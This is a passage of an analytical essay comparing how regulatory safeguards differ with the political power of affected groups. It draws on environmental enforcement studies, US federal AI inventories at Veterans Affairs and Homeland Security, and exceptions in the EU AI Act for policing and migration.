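Researchers can observe only the official rate. To infer the other rows, Konisky and Reenock estimated two equations together, one for whether a plant breaks the law and one for whether officials record it. This works only with a variable that affects one but not the other. They used the rank of the official who must approve enforcement actions, which ranges from field officers in some states to the head of the agency in others. This rank could plausibly affect what an agency records, but plant managers probably don't know or care about it.

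Konisky and Reenock estimated that plants in poorer and more Hispanic areas were more likely to break the law and that officials were less likely to record those violations. They found neither effect in Black areas, and they note that they would have missed this difference if they had treated all minorities as one group.

The gap for Hispanic areas was smaller where local environmental justice groups were active. Konisky and Reenock's model predicted that, across about 6,900 facilities, a ten-percentage-point rise in the Hispanic share of the local population would add about 150 unrecorded violators where no groups were active, but about 50 where groups were strongest. Neither voter turnout nor campaign donations reduced the gap. The groups did not reduce the gap for poor areas, but most groups in the data represented people of colour and were not organised around poverty.

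The same increase in the Hispanic share predicted nearly 140 more unrecorded violators where senior managers had the final say, compared with 80 where field officers did. Konisky and Reenock think this is because legislators and federal overseers judge an agency partly by its compliance rate, which gives managers a reason to overlook violations where the neighbours are unlikely to notice. They do not assume that managers are prejudiced, or even that they falsify anything. A manager could get the same result by sending inspectors elsewhere.

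The results fit more than one of the four explanations for weak safeguards. Officials may expect no trouble from these neighbourhoods, or they may get fewer tips from residents who lack the time and resources to watch a plant. Active groups would help in both cases.

The estimates also need some caution, because many coefficients in the two equations are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign. The coefficient for the Hispanic share is +0.0069 for breaking the law and −0.0069 for officials recording it, and the coefficients for class, local groups and having a Democratic governor follow the same pattern. The pattern may be real, since plants could well break the law more where they expect officials not to record it. But the data contain only the product of the two probabilities, so they may not have been enough to estimate each one separately. The finding that something differs in Hispanic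 and poor areas is probably more reliable than the exact numbers of unrecorded violators.

### Why the results differ

| Evidence | What it measures | Minority areas | Poor areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Konisky, counties, 1985–2000 | All state actions added together | No clear gap | Fewer |
| Shadbegian and Gray, four cities, 2000–2002 | Number of inspections and actions | Slightly fewer, not significant | Slightly more, not significant |
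| State water inspections, 2001–2017 | Priority given to known violators | Fades in Hispanic areas, steady in Black ones | Fades, then reverses |
| Konisky and Reenock, air polluters, 2001–2004 | Whether officials record violations | Less often in Hispanic areas, no gap in Black ones | Less often |
| Atlas, federal court cases, 1985–1991 | Size of the penalty | Higher | No consistent gap |

Many of these results are compatible because they concern different stages of enforcement. Officials could overlook violators in Hispanic areas and still fine the ones they catch as heavily as violators elsewhere.

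Findings also depend on the period studied. Konisky and Reenock suggest that by 2001 the environmental justice movement was so well established in many Black communities that companies and officials had learned to expect opposition there. Konisky's *The Limited Effects of Federal Environmental Justice Policy on State Enforcement* offers some support. After the federal government adopted environmental justice measures in the mid-1990s, states enforced the air pollution law more in areas with large Black populations and less in areas with large poor or Hispanic populations. A study that pooled the years before and after could average out both changes.

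Controlling for a plant's past violations is a less obvious source of disagreement. If officials overlook violations in certain areas, controlling for recorded violations hides part of the unfairness it should help to measure. Shadbegian and Gray controlled for whether each factory had been out of compliance in 1997, which seems sensible because regulators should watch known offenders more closely.

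Suppose a plant in a rich area and a plant in a poor area pollute equally, but officials record a violation only at the one in the rich area. Because of that record, they inspect it six times over the next three years and the other plant twice. A researcher who controls for past violations will compare the first plant with other known offenders and the second with plants that have clean records. Both will seem to get the normal number of inspections, although the second got fewer only because officials overlooked its violation.

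Comparing how often officials act on recorded violations has the same flaw. Suppose two areas each have 100 real violations, and officials record 80 in the first and 40 in the second. If they act on half of those they record, the rate is 50% in both areas, but they have acted on 40% of the real violations in the first area and 20% in the second.

Controlling for past violations probably isn't the main reason Shadbegian and Gray found so little, since past violations had a significant effect in only some of their models. Leaving out the control wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because plants do differ in how often they break the law. A better approach is to measure violations independently of where officials choose to look, for example with air monitors outside the plant's fence or randomly assigned inspections, which researchers have used in an experiment in Gujarat, India.

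### Applying this to AI oversight

For AI, the closest equivalent of an agency's list of violators is a log of complaints, appeals and reported errors, which leaves out people who cannot complain. An agency that audits the systems with the most appeals could therefore neglect those whose errors people are least able to appeal. To test this, someone would have to recheck a random sample of decisions, including unchallenged ones, and measure what share of each group's errors appeared in the log.

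Fines are probably an even worse measure for AI than for pollution, because public bodies often operate AI systems. About a quarter of Atlas's cases had public defendants, and he counted all hospitals and schools as public. With other features of the case held constant, public defendants paid about $27,000 for a violation that cost a business $40,000.

The pollution studies give good reason to expect gaps in AI oversight, but only at some stages and for some groups. Researchers will need to measure income, race and political organisation separately, since a poor group with an active campaign may fare better than an equally poor group without one. Political organisation can also take several forms, such as voter turnout and local groups. In Shadbegian and Gray's four cities, areas with higher turnout got more inspections. In Konisky and Reenock's data, local groups helped close the gap for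 Hispanic areas, but turnout did not. Immigrants without citizenship generally cannot vote but can still have the support of organised groups, so turnout would be a poor measure of their influence over an AI system.

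## One US government AI rule, applied to veterans and to immigrants

Studies of pollution enforcement test whether officials apply a single law equally in different places. Federal AI policy allows a similar comparison between agencies. In April 2025, OMB gave nearly every US agency the same list of safeguards for high-impact AI and the same one-year deadline to put them in place. The list applied to both the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides medical care and benefits to veterans, and the Department of Homeland Security, whose agencies detain and deport immigrants.

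Veterans vote and have large organisations that lobby for them, while most people facing deportation cannot vote and many have no lawyer. If safeguards depend on the ability to object, Veterans Affairs should have done more than Homeland Security by the deadline. On paper it did, but many other differences between the two departments could explain the gap.

### The rule and its deadline

In memo M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025, OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the seven minimum practices for every high-impact system. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not comply.

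For each system, an official has to sign the impact assessment and accept the remaining risk. OMB encourages agencies to give this job to someone accountable for the results of the work the AI supports. In a hospital that person answers for patients' health, but in an immigration agency they may answer for arrests and deportations. This requirement could therefore protect patients better than it protects people immigration agents stop.

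Agencies must presume that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including diagnosing patients and recognising faces in law enforcement. Officials can exempt a system from the minimum practices by reclassifying it, running it as a limited pilot or granting a waiver.

The public can follow some of this through AI inventories, the lists of AI uses that most agencies must publish at least once a year. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Agencies write their own entries, and some offices are unsure what to report, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The inventories therefore may not accurately show how agencies use AI.

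### What agencies had reported by each date

Agencies began posting their 2025 inventories in January 2026. Veterans Affairs listed the most high-impact uses, 174 including tools still in development, according to a February Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government*. Homeland Security listed 51, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It had decided that another 46 uses did not qualify as high-impact, although OMB presumes that they do.

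OMB then combined the agencies' lists and last updated the result on 14 April. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, the combined inventory has 3,611 uses, including 445 high-impact ones, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. The department's increase from 174 to 215 may reflect late or revised entries rather than 41 new tools launched in two months.

FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, also asked 28 agencies how they had met the April deadline. The table shows some of the results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

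| Agency | Public record in mid-April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs | All nine safeguard fields filled in for 90 high-impact systems in use |
| Labor | One high-impact system, with all practices reportedly in place |
| NASA | One high-impact system, with monitoring plans and independent review unfinished |
| State | Two high-impact systems, with no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One high-impact system in use, with some requirements unmet |
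| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | No updated inventory |

A department's failure to post an update is not a reliable sign that the people it deals with are powerless. Homeland Security and Justice, which do much of the federal government's policing, are in the last row, but so is Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, who vote in large numbers. Health and Human Services may have had little to update, since very few of its AI uses are high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. But Transportation and Commerce are in that row too, and they deal with industries that have many lobbyists.

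Veterans Affairs seems to have pulled ahead only around the deadline. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published its analysis on 15 April and found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use across the government lacked some of the required safeguard information. That figure probably misses most of the changes agencies made that month.

At least 46 of the 94 systems at Veterans Affairs had incomplete entries, assuming that the two sets of figures describe the same systems. The 94 include the 90 in the table and four that the department retired or moved back to development around the deadline. Other agencies had 230 high-impact uses. Even if all 230 were in operation, only about 48 systems in the entire government could have had complete entries. Even if all 48 belonged to Veterans Affairs, its other 46 systems had gaps.

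Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had generally filled in the safeguard fields but had also moved a few systems outside the requirement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of the department that arrests and deports people inside the country, had retired Hurricane Score, a tool it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. The deadline may have helped to end the use of a risky system on people with little power, though ICE could instead have dropped it because it did not work.

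Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the campaign group Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what happened between April and July with the systems that had no published safeguards. The inventory entries don't show whether Homeland Security had the safeguards in place and published them late, or kept using systems that M-25-21 required it to switch off.

### A colonoscopy tool and a face-recognition app

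One of the 90 systems at Veterans Affairs helps staff review colonoscopy results. Software of this kind usually marks possible polyps on an image for a doctor to check. The doctor can ignore a mark on healthy tissue and may still spot a polyp the software misses. The patient has agreed to the examination and knows who is responsible for it. Diagnostic software like this also generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, the US medical regulator, whatever OMB requires.

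Even so, a veteran would find it hard to contest a mistake by this tool. A patient with a missed polyp goes home believing that nothing is wrong, and a cancer that doctors find years later is hard to trace to the software. Veterans have power mostly as a group, through elections and organisations. Individually, they may be no better than anyone else at detecting the tool's errors.

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets immigration agents photograph a person's face or scan their fingerprints and compare them with government records. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed it, and ICE has used it since 20 May 2025. 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed the app to the public the following month, based on leaked emails. Its face matching relies on a system that CBP normally uses to photograph people entering or leaving the country.

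By February 2026 the app drew on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents were using those images when detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. The size of the databases makes testing important. Even if the software wrongly matched two strangers only once in every billion comparisons, a search of all 1.2 billion images would produce about one false match on average.

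In January 2026, eight months after the app's launch, ICE had not finished its impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. FedScoop found in the inventory that ICE was still working on plans to monitor for harm and had no fail-safe and no process for appealing a result. MeriTalk, another government technology site, reported that the independent evaluation and operator training were also incomplete.

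It is less clear whether ICE was already breaking the rule. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact system, and ICE launched Mobile Fortify about seven weeks after OMB issued the memo. But agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document their practices, so ICE could have argued in January, though not after the deadline, that it still had time.

ICE states in its inventory entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. OMB's rules still require ICE to test them. An agency without access to a model has to test it in some other way, such as by sending it queries and checking the results.

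The privacy group EPIC (2025) and 24 other organisations wrote to Homeland Security's chief privacy officer in November 2025 to demand that ICE stop using face recognition in the field. People could not opt out of a scan by ICE's app, Mobile Fortify, and the department planned to keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. ICE did not write a separate privacy assessment for the app because privacy officers had concluded that existing documents covered it. One of those documents deals with people under investigation or subject to deportation, but agents can use the app on anyone they meet.

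EPIC and its allies were most alarmed by press reports that ICE agents could treat a match as settling a person's immigration status even when other evidence contradicted it. The one mistaken identification of a US citizen that they cite dates from April 2025, before ICE began using Mobile Fortify. That case is evidence that immigration officers can trust a biometric match too much, but not that the app made an error.

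ICE used the app on a large scale before its safeguards were in place. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that federal agents used it throughout an enforcement campaign in Minnesota in early 2026 that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests. In June 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) revealed that ICE planned to offer a face-recognition app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Some local police already had access to one that month, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

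As of October 2026, Homeland Security still listed Mobile Fortify as a high-impact system in use. ICE now reports "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gives no monitoring results or error rate, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This entry comes from the update that appeared in July, though EconoTimes dates the update to 12 June. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

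The department's own AI rules have also become easier to set aside. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements. A waiver must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so it should not override M-25-21.

In January, Mobile Fortify had limited safeguards, even though it can contribute to a person's detention. By April, the colonoscopy tool had a complete set on paper, although a doctor can catch its errors before they affect the patient. This fits the claim that people who cannot contest a system get weaker protection, but it does not show that their inability to contest it was the cause.

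### Other reasons for the gap

Homeland Security's funding had lapsed more than 50 days before FedScoop's April survey, and a 43-day government shutdown had disrupted its work the previous autumn. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that these disruptions did not excuse the department, because it had known about the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been preparing for similar requirements since March 2024.

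The lapse may well explain why Homeland Security's update came in July instead of April, but it cannot explain the gaps in January, before the lapse began. The autumn shutdown does little to explain those gaps either, because ICE had been using Mobile Fortify for more than four months when the shutdown started, and M-25-21 called for an impact assessment before the first day of use.

Police agencies also have reason to keep their methods secret, since suspects can avoid techniques they know about. Law enforcement was Homeland Security's most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Secrecy could explain some of the vague entries at the Justice Department, which described the output of one FBI tool only as "text". But it does not explain ICE's January entry on Mobile Fortify, where the agency openly reported that the work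 was unfinished.

Medicine's safety culture is harder to rule out as an explanation. Hospitals were testing equipment, reporting incidents and reviewing mistakes long before OMB had an AI policy. Staff who buy diagnostic software may already have trial results and a monitoring plan, and can copy these into an inventory. So Veterans Affairs could have filled in its forms quickly even if nobody there considered veterans' votes.

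But some of the department's high-impact systems are not medical, such as a voice bot for call centres and a cybersecurity tool cited by Government Executive. If systems like these were among the 90 with complete entries, medical habits can't be the whole explanation. The department may have had a better-run AI office.

There is little direct evidence that pressure from veterans made the difference. An official at Veterans of Foreign Wars, a major veterans' organisation, told the Washington Post that human judgement was essential when AI affected veterans, but nothing suggests that such comments led the Department of Veterans Affairs to complete its entries. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the department's 2025 inventory had less detail on protecting veterans than its 2024 inventory. Veterans did not lose their political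 influence in that year, so something else must have caused the decline.

Immigrants did have people speaking for them. Twenty-five organisations objected to Mobile Fortify, Democratic lawmakers criticised it and journalists covered it heavily, while the colonoscopy tool attracted hardly any attention. ICE kept using the app. The criticism and coverage could embarrass the agency, but the administration that directs it wanted more deportations. An official who delayed the app to finish an assessment might have had more to fear than one who let agents use it.

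Another possibility is that agencies take better care of the people they exist to serve. Veterans are the clients of Veterans Affairs, while immigrants are the people ICE is trying to find. Differences in political power would produce the same pattern in these two cases, but the two explanations lead to different expectations for a poor person applying for disability benefits, who is a client with little power, or a wealthy company under investigation, which is a target with a lot of power.

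A few Homeland Security systems affect people other than immigrants, so they provide a fairer test. In January 2026, ICE began using AI to screen job applications. Applicants can generally vote and can look for work elsewhere, so they have more options than someone facing deportation. Yet ICE started using the tool with incomplete testing, impact assessment, independent review and monitoring plans. This suggests ICE was lax about safeguards in general.

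By July ICE had retired the job application tool and Hurricane Score, which affected only immigrants, but had kept Mobile Fortify. The retirements therefore do not clearly favour job applicants over immigrants. Air travellers did not get every safeguard either. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, introduced a high-impact screening tool called Answer Engine in June 2026, and Homeland Security marked the appeal requirement "not applicable".

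The app's own users provide a better reason to suspect unequal treatment. When a face match fails or is in doubt, CBP and the Transportation Security Administration check the traveller's identity documents, according to EPIC. If ICE agents can disregard such documents, travellers get a safeguard that people on the street do not, even though both groups face the same department and closely related technology. The setting could explain part of this difference, because travellers usually carry identification and officers have somewhere to check it, but it would not explain why an agent should ignore a document that a person produces.

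The comparison is also imperfect because Mobile Fortify scans citizens too, including some who vote and can afford lawyers, and agents may not know a person's status until after the scan. Its safeguards are therefore not purely a measure of how the government treats people who cannot vote.

### Why a complete form proves little

In February, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reports. In that inventory, ICE disclosed that Mobile Fortify had no appeal process. GAO was checking whether the information was there, and an agency can meet that requirement by truthfully reporting that a safeguard does not exist.

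An agency can also complete the form without covering the most important risk. OMB's 2024 memo explicitly required agencies to check whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups, and M-25-21 does not repeat that requirement. Agencies must still describe the data they hold on legally protected groups and plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination. But ICE could fill in every field for Mobile Fortify without publishing separate error rates for Black, Asian and white faces, even though EPIC cites federal tests in which face recognition made more mistakes with women and people of colour.

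The same doubts apply to Veterans Affairs. The department described its own safeguards in the nine completed fields, and nobody outside it has to check those descriptions. The 90 entries therefore do not prove that 90 groups of patients are well protected.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

A better test would hold the competing explanations constant one at a time.

| Systems to compare | What stays the same | Expected result if power to contest is the cause |
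| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical and benefit systems at Veterans Affairs | The group affected and its political influence | Similar safeguards |
| Homeland Security systems used on air travellers and on immigrants | The department and its funding | Weaker safeguards for immigrants |
| Justice Department systems used on prisoners and on companies | The department and its reasons for secrecy | Weaker safeguards for prisoners |

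If medical culture were the main cause, benefit systems at Veterans Affairs should have weaker safeguards than medical ones, even though both serve veterans. If agencies mainly protect the people they serve, a tool that checks a benefit agency's clients for fraud should have weaker safeguards than one that helps the same people apply, because fraud checks treat them as suspects.

All these comparisons require knowing when an agency completed each practice and when it began using the system. If an inventory only records "yes" in July, readers cannot tell whether an assessment came before the first scan or a year after it. Dates would also show how much work stopped during the funding lapse.

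Researchers would then need to check whether the safeguards work. They could recheck a random sample of decisions, as with complaint logs, to see what share of the errors affecting each group the agency had already found. They could also record how long the agency took to correct those errors and what happened to the people affected in the meantime. If Veterans Affairs had caught most of its mistakes and ICE only a few, that would be much stronger evidence that safeguards are weaker for immigrants than the number of completed fields.

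The current inventories give only a rough picture of AI use in benefits and prisons. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, reported 17 AI uses that help deliver services or process benefits, according to Brookings. The federal Bureau of Prisons is part of the Justice Department, which reported 314 uses, 170 of them for law enforcement, and had posted no update by mid-April. Brookings's 85% figure covers the whole government, so it does not show whether pensioners' safeguards were more complete than prisoners'.

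Better federal data would still leave out most of the people in these groups, because M-25-21 does not apply to state governments. States and counties hold the great majority of American prisoners, and states largely decide who qualifies for food aid and for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

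## How political voice shapes the rules

Safeguards often get stronger because people put pressure on officials. People notice that a system is harming them, find others with the same problem and organise. Officials then tighten the rules to relieve the pressure from votes, lawsuits or press coverage. This can work even if no official cares about the people harmed, but it gives officials no reason to help people who can't put pressure on them.

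The process breaks down at different points for different groups. Noncitizens often know what an agency did to them, and many have organisations that speak for them. But they generally can't vote in national elections, and a complaint may draw the attention of the agency that can deport them. Prisoners live together and can compare experiences, but the prison controls their mail, phone calls and meetings, and nearly every US state takes away their vote while they serve a sentence for a serious crime. Young children may not recognise a harm. People abroad probably have the least leverage. Applicants for Canadian visas, for example, live all over the world, rarely know each other and depend on a minister who answers to Canadian voters.

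Any of these groups can do well if someone more powerful takes up their case, so a test of the political explanation has to consider a group's advocates as well as its votes.

### What waste companies were avoiding

The siting studies suggest that waste companies chose places where they expected the least resistance, but the locations of facilities don't show what the companies were trying to avoid. Hamilton (1995), in *Testing for environmental racism*, instead studied where operators of commercial hazardous waste facilities planned to add capacity between 1987 and 1992. The neighbours already live there when a company plans an expansion, so people moving in afterwards cannot explain the pattern.

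He set three explanations against each other:

- Discrimination: companies or politicians prefer to put waste near minorities, even where another site would be cheaper. If so, race should predict expansions after controlling for other factors.
- Willingness to pay: people with more money or education would give up more to live somewhere clean, so a company would owe them more for the same pollution. Income and education should then predict expansions.
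- Collective action: a company pays for the harm it does only if residents organise and make it pay. What matters then is how likely they are to fight, however badly the plant affects them.

The areas where companies planned to expand were 25% nonwhite on average, compared with 18% where they planned no net expansion. Any of the three explanations could produce that gap, because minority residents were also poorer on average and often less likely to vote. When Hamilton compared the three explanations, the likelihood of collective action best accounted for which neighbourhoods the companies picked.

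He could not observe future campaigns, so he used voter turnout as a sign of how readily residents would organise. In both voting and fighting a landfill, the people who take part bear the burden, but everyone shares the benefit, including those who stay at home. Where many people vote despite this, many will probably also turn up to a hearing.

Suppose a company can expand in town A for $10 million or in town B for $10.5 million. An organised campaign against the expansion would add $4 million in delays, legal fees and compensation, and the chance of a campaign is 50% in A and 10% in B. The expected cost is then $12 million in A and $10.9 million in B. The company picks B, although building itself costs more there and its managers may know nothing about who lives in either town.

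This is some of the best evidence that the ability to object affects where hazards go, but it has limits. Companies do not carry out every plan, and the study compares zip codes, which can hide who lives closest to a facility. Turnout also depends partly on race. Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s, and in a neighbourhood with many noncitizens, turnout as a share of all adults will be low even if most citizens vote. So even if turnout predicts expansions better than race does, racial discrimination may still partly explain low turnout.

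Waste companies feel political pressure only indirectly, through delays and legal bills. Legislators deal with voters directly, so political voice should matter at least as much for the rules they write.

### Police and migration in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets rules for employers, schools, police forces and border agencies in a single law, so those rules can be compared. Its list of high-risk uses has a separate heading for migration, asylum and border control, as it does for policing, work and education. The rules for these areas differ in their exceptions.

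*Automating Authority*, published in April 2025 by the London civil liberties group Statewatch, lists many of these exceptions. Statewatch opposes most police and border uses of AI, and some of the exceptions are less unusual than its list suggests. For example, it objects that police and migration agencies assess their own systems' compliance without outside review, but companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring software do the same. The list predates the main amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), so each exception needs checking against the amendment.

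The public will be able to read most of the EU's database of high-risk AI systems, but not the entries for police, migration, asylum and border systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49* page, those go into a "secure non-public section" that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. Statewatch says even these authorities get less information, since the entries need not describe the data a system uses or how it works. An asylum seeker's lawyer therefore can't use the database to find out whether the asylum agency has such a system.

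The 2026 amendments did not change that article, though they cut some of the database's other requirements. A company that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it falls under a listed use, must still register it, but no longer has to summarize its reasons or list the countries where the system is available. Entries for police and border systems never required the summary, so the amendment slightly narrowed the gap by lowering the standard for everyone else.

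Another exception is that the Act covers affected people only if they are located in the EU. If an EU country uses AI to help refuse a visa to somebody in Lagos, the applicant has no right under the Act to an explanation of the AI's role, although data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights may provide one. The duties to test and document a high-risk system still apply to an agency in the EU wherever the applicants live, so Statewatch goes too far in concluding that people applying from abroad get none of the Act's protections. But these applicants do lose the means to contest the system themselves. The 2026 amendments left this exception unchanged too.

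The third exception gives AI components of the EU's large migration and police databases until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were in use before 2 August 2027. Those databases hold records on visa applicants, asylum seekers and people crossing the border, among others. Two of the systems, for visas and for travel authorisations, will use algorithmic profiling to judge whether a traveller poses a "security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risk". The Act's bans apply to them in the meantime, but its high-risk duties do not.

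The European Union's amendments kept the 2030 date but moved the start of the main duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The delay covers hiring, education and credit as well as policing and migration, so it is not evidence that lawmakers singled out people without votes.

Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply. Older systems are those in use before the main duties begin, so postponing those duties by 16 months also gave agencies 16 more months to launch systems that do not have to comply until 2030. The deadline for the large databases is only five months later. Private companies' older systems never have to comply unless their design changes significantly. A job applicant screened by an employer's old software could therefore have less protection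 than an asylum seeker, the opposite of what the political explanation predicts.

The Act's bans fit the explanation better.

| Practice | Work and education | Policing | Migration and borders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading people's emotions | Ban, with narrow exceptions | No ban | No ban |
| Predicting crimes from a profile alone | Not relevant | Ban | No equivalent ban |
| Live face recognition in public places | Outside the ban | Ban, with exceptions | Outside the ban |
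| Provider's database entry | Public | Non-public | Non-public |

EU lawmakers banned emotion recognition at work and in schools because of the imbalance of power in those settings. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in EU institutions, pointed out that this reason is "even more applicable" to law enforcement and also applies to migration and asylum. Suspects and asylum seekers have few allies comparable to workers' unions or pupils' parents.

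The second row compares two uses of coercive state power, so police secrecy and security are less likely to explain the difference. A police force is not allowed to predict that a person will commit a crime purely from a profile, but an immigration agency is allowed to use a profile to predict that a traveller will break immigration rules. Citizens can be subjected to the first practice, but rarely to the second.

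Other rows show the pattern less clearly. Police exceptions expose voters as well as foreigners, since anyone can walk past a camera. The ban on live face recognition covers only law enforcement, so it leaves out workplaces as well as borders. Public authorities must also register their use of most high-risk systems, a duty the Act does not place on private employers. The pattern is strongest where a rule affects almost only noncitizens.

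### Who asked for the exceptions

Police forces lobbied on the Act for years. In 2020 the officials who link national forces to Europol, the EU's police agency, agreed to set up the European Clearing Board. By 2023 France and the Netherlands were jointly leading its group on AI. Documents obtained by Statewatch show that the group met at least 19 times between the Act's proposal and its adoption. The Act was on the agenda at all but one of those meetings. In March 2022 the group was drafting a two-page position paper while a working party of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, prepared to discuss the Act's articles on law enforcement.

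One internal document credits the group with "important changes" to the Council's position, including on live face recognition and on whether police must publicly disclose which AI systems they use. Statewatch could not verify the claim, and lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their success. Governments run police forces, so they may have wanted these changes anyway.

The governments' own arguments are better documented. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), a report for the journalism group Investigate Europe, analyses more than 100 documents from closed meetings. On 18 November 2022, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted the EU's AI Act to exclude AI used for national security, whichever authority used it. Eight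 other governments, including Italy, Sweden and Hungary, later backed this position, and the final text includes the exclusion.

A year before France, while chairing the Council's meetings, Slovenia proposed leaving out systems used exclusively for national security, according to *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, an update from the digital rights network EDRi. Spain defended predictive policing, and Ireland, Finland and the Czech Republic opposed a complete ban on it. In November 2023 Greece demanded that any ban on live biometric identification explicitly exclude prisons and border zones, where people have unusually little power to object.

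Migrants' advocates were also organised. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that in December 2022, 163 civil society organisations complained that the Act did not adequately prevent harm from AI in migration. A coalition called Protect Not Surveil asked lawmakers to extend the ban on profile-based crime prediction to immigration, asylum and border control, but lawmakers did not. Another coalition, Reclaim Your Face, wanted a full ban on mass biometric surveillance and got the partial ban on police use. Migration did stay on the high-risk list, but it had been there since the Commission's first draft.

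The first steps of the process worked, since people noticed the harm and 163 organisations objected to it. But the organisations could not impose consequences on governments that ignored them. In the pollution data, local groups helped Hispanic neighbourhoods, where officials recorded more of the violations if such groups were active. Those groups had an easier task because they wanted officials to apply an existing law to somebody else's factory, whereas the migrants' groups wanted governments to restrict their own police and border agencies.

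### Children and their proxies

Children are a useful test because they can't vote either. If the vote mattered most, they should be about as badly protected as noncitizens.

People who can contest AI safeguards seem to be much better protected. In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, began generating millions of intimate images of people without their consent, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. A global backlash followed, and the European Commission opened an investigation in January. By July the European Union had added a ban on AI systems that produce such images of identifiable people or child sexual abuse material. Providers break the ban if they design a system to produce this material, or if that result is foreseeable and they lack reasonable safeguards against it.

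The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal began. The same regulation postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027.

American children have had help from state attorneys general, who can demand documents from companies and sue them. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida had sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says that its protections for young users lead the industry. The suits have not yet produced a judgment, so they show that powerful officials will act on children's behalf, but not yet that this has strengthened any safeguard.

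Children cannot vote, but they may end up better protected than adults in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI companions. After the company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December the company named a winning bidder and said that user data would go with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The sale still needs court approval. The objection may not be why the company excluded children's data, since it had already faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users and had its own motives for doing so.

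These cases suggest that having a powerful proxy matters more than having a vote, although the proxies' power also depends on votes. Most US states elect their attorney general, and parents are a large part of the electorate, so suing a technology company on behalf of children appeals to voters. An attorney general who sues on behalf of immigrants may win votes in some states and lose them in others.

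Children had advantages besides their proxies. Adult women, who can vote, were among the main victims of the Grok images. The images were public, so nobody needed technical knowledge to see the harm. The defendants were companies, whereas migrants' advocates faced governments. Where the harm was harder to see, children did no better than anyone else. The EU classes AI that helps decide school admissions or grade students as high-risk, and lawmakers postponed its safeguards along with those for other high-risk systems.

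People may also feel more sympathy for children than for migrants or prisoners. Children who lack an effective proxy, such as unaccompanied asylum seekers and children in state care who have no parent to vote and complain for them, could help separate the two explanations. If sympathy is what protects children, AI systems used on these children should have safeguards as good as those on systems used on other children, but if proxies are, the safeguards should be noticeably weaker.

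### If voters prefer weaker safeguards

Weak safeguards for police and border systems might reflect a democratic choice rather than neglect. Many voters want secure borders and effective policing, and may accept weaker safeguards to get them. Elected governments argued for the exceptions, and the directly elected European Parliament approved the final text. On this view, people who call the gap between a worker's safeguards and an asylum seeker's a failure of representation are just objecting to the result.

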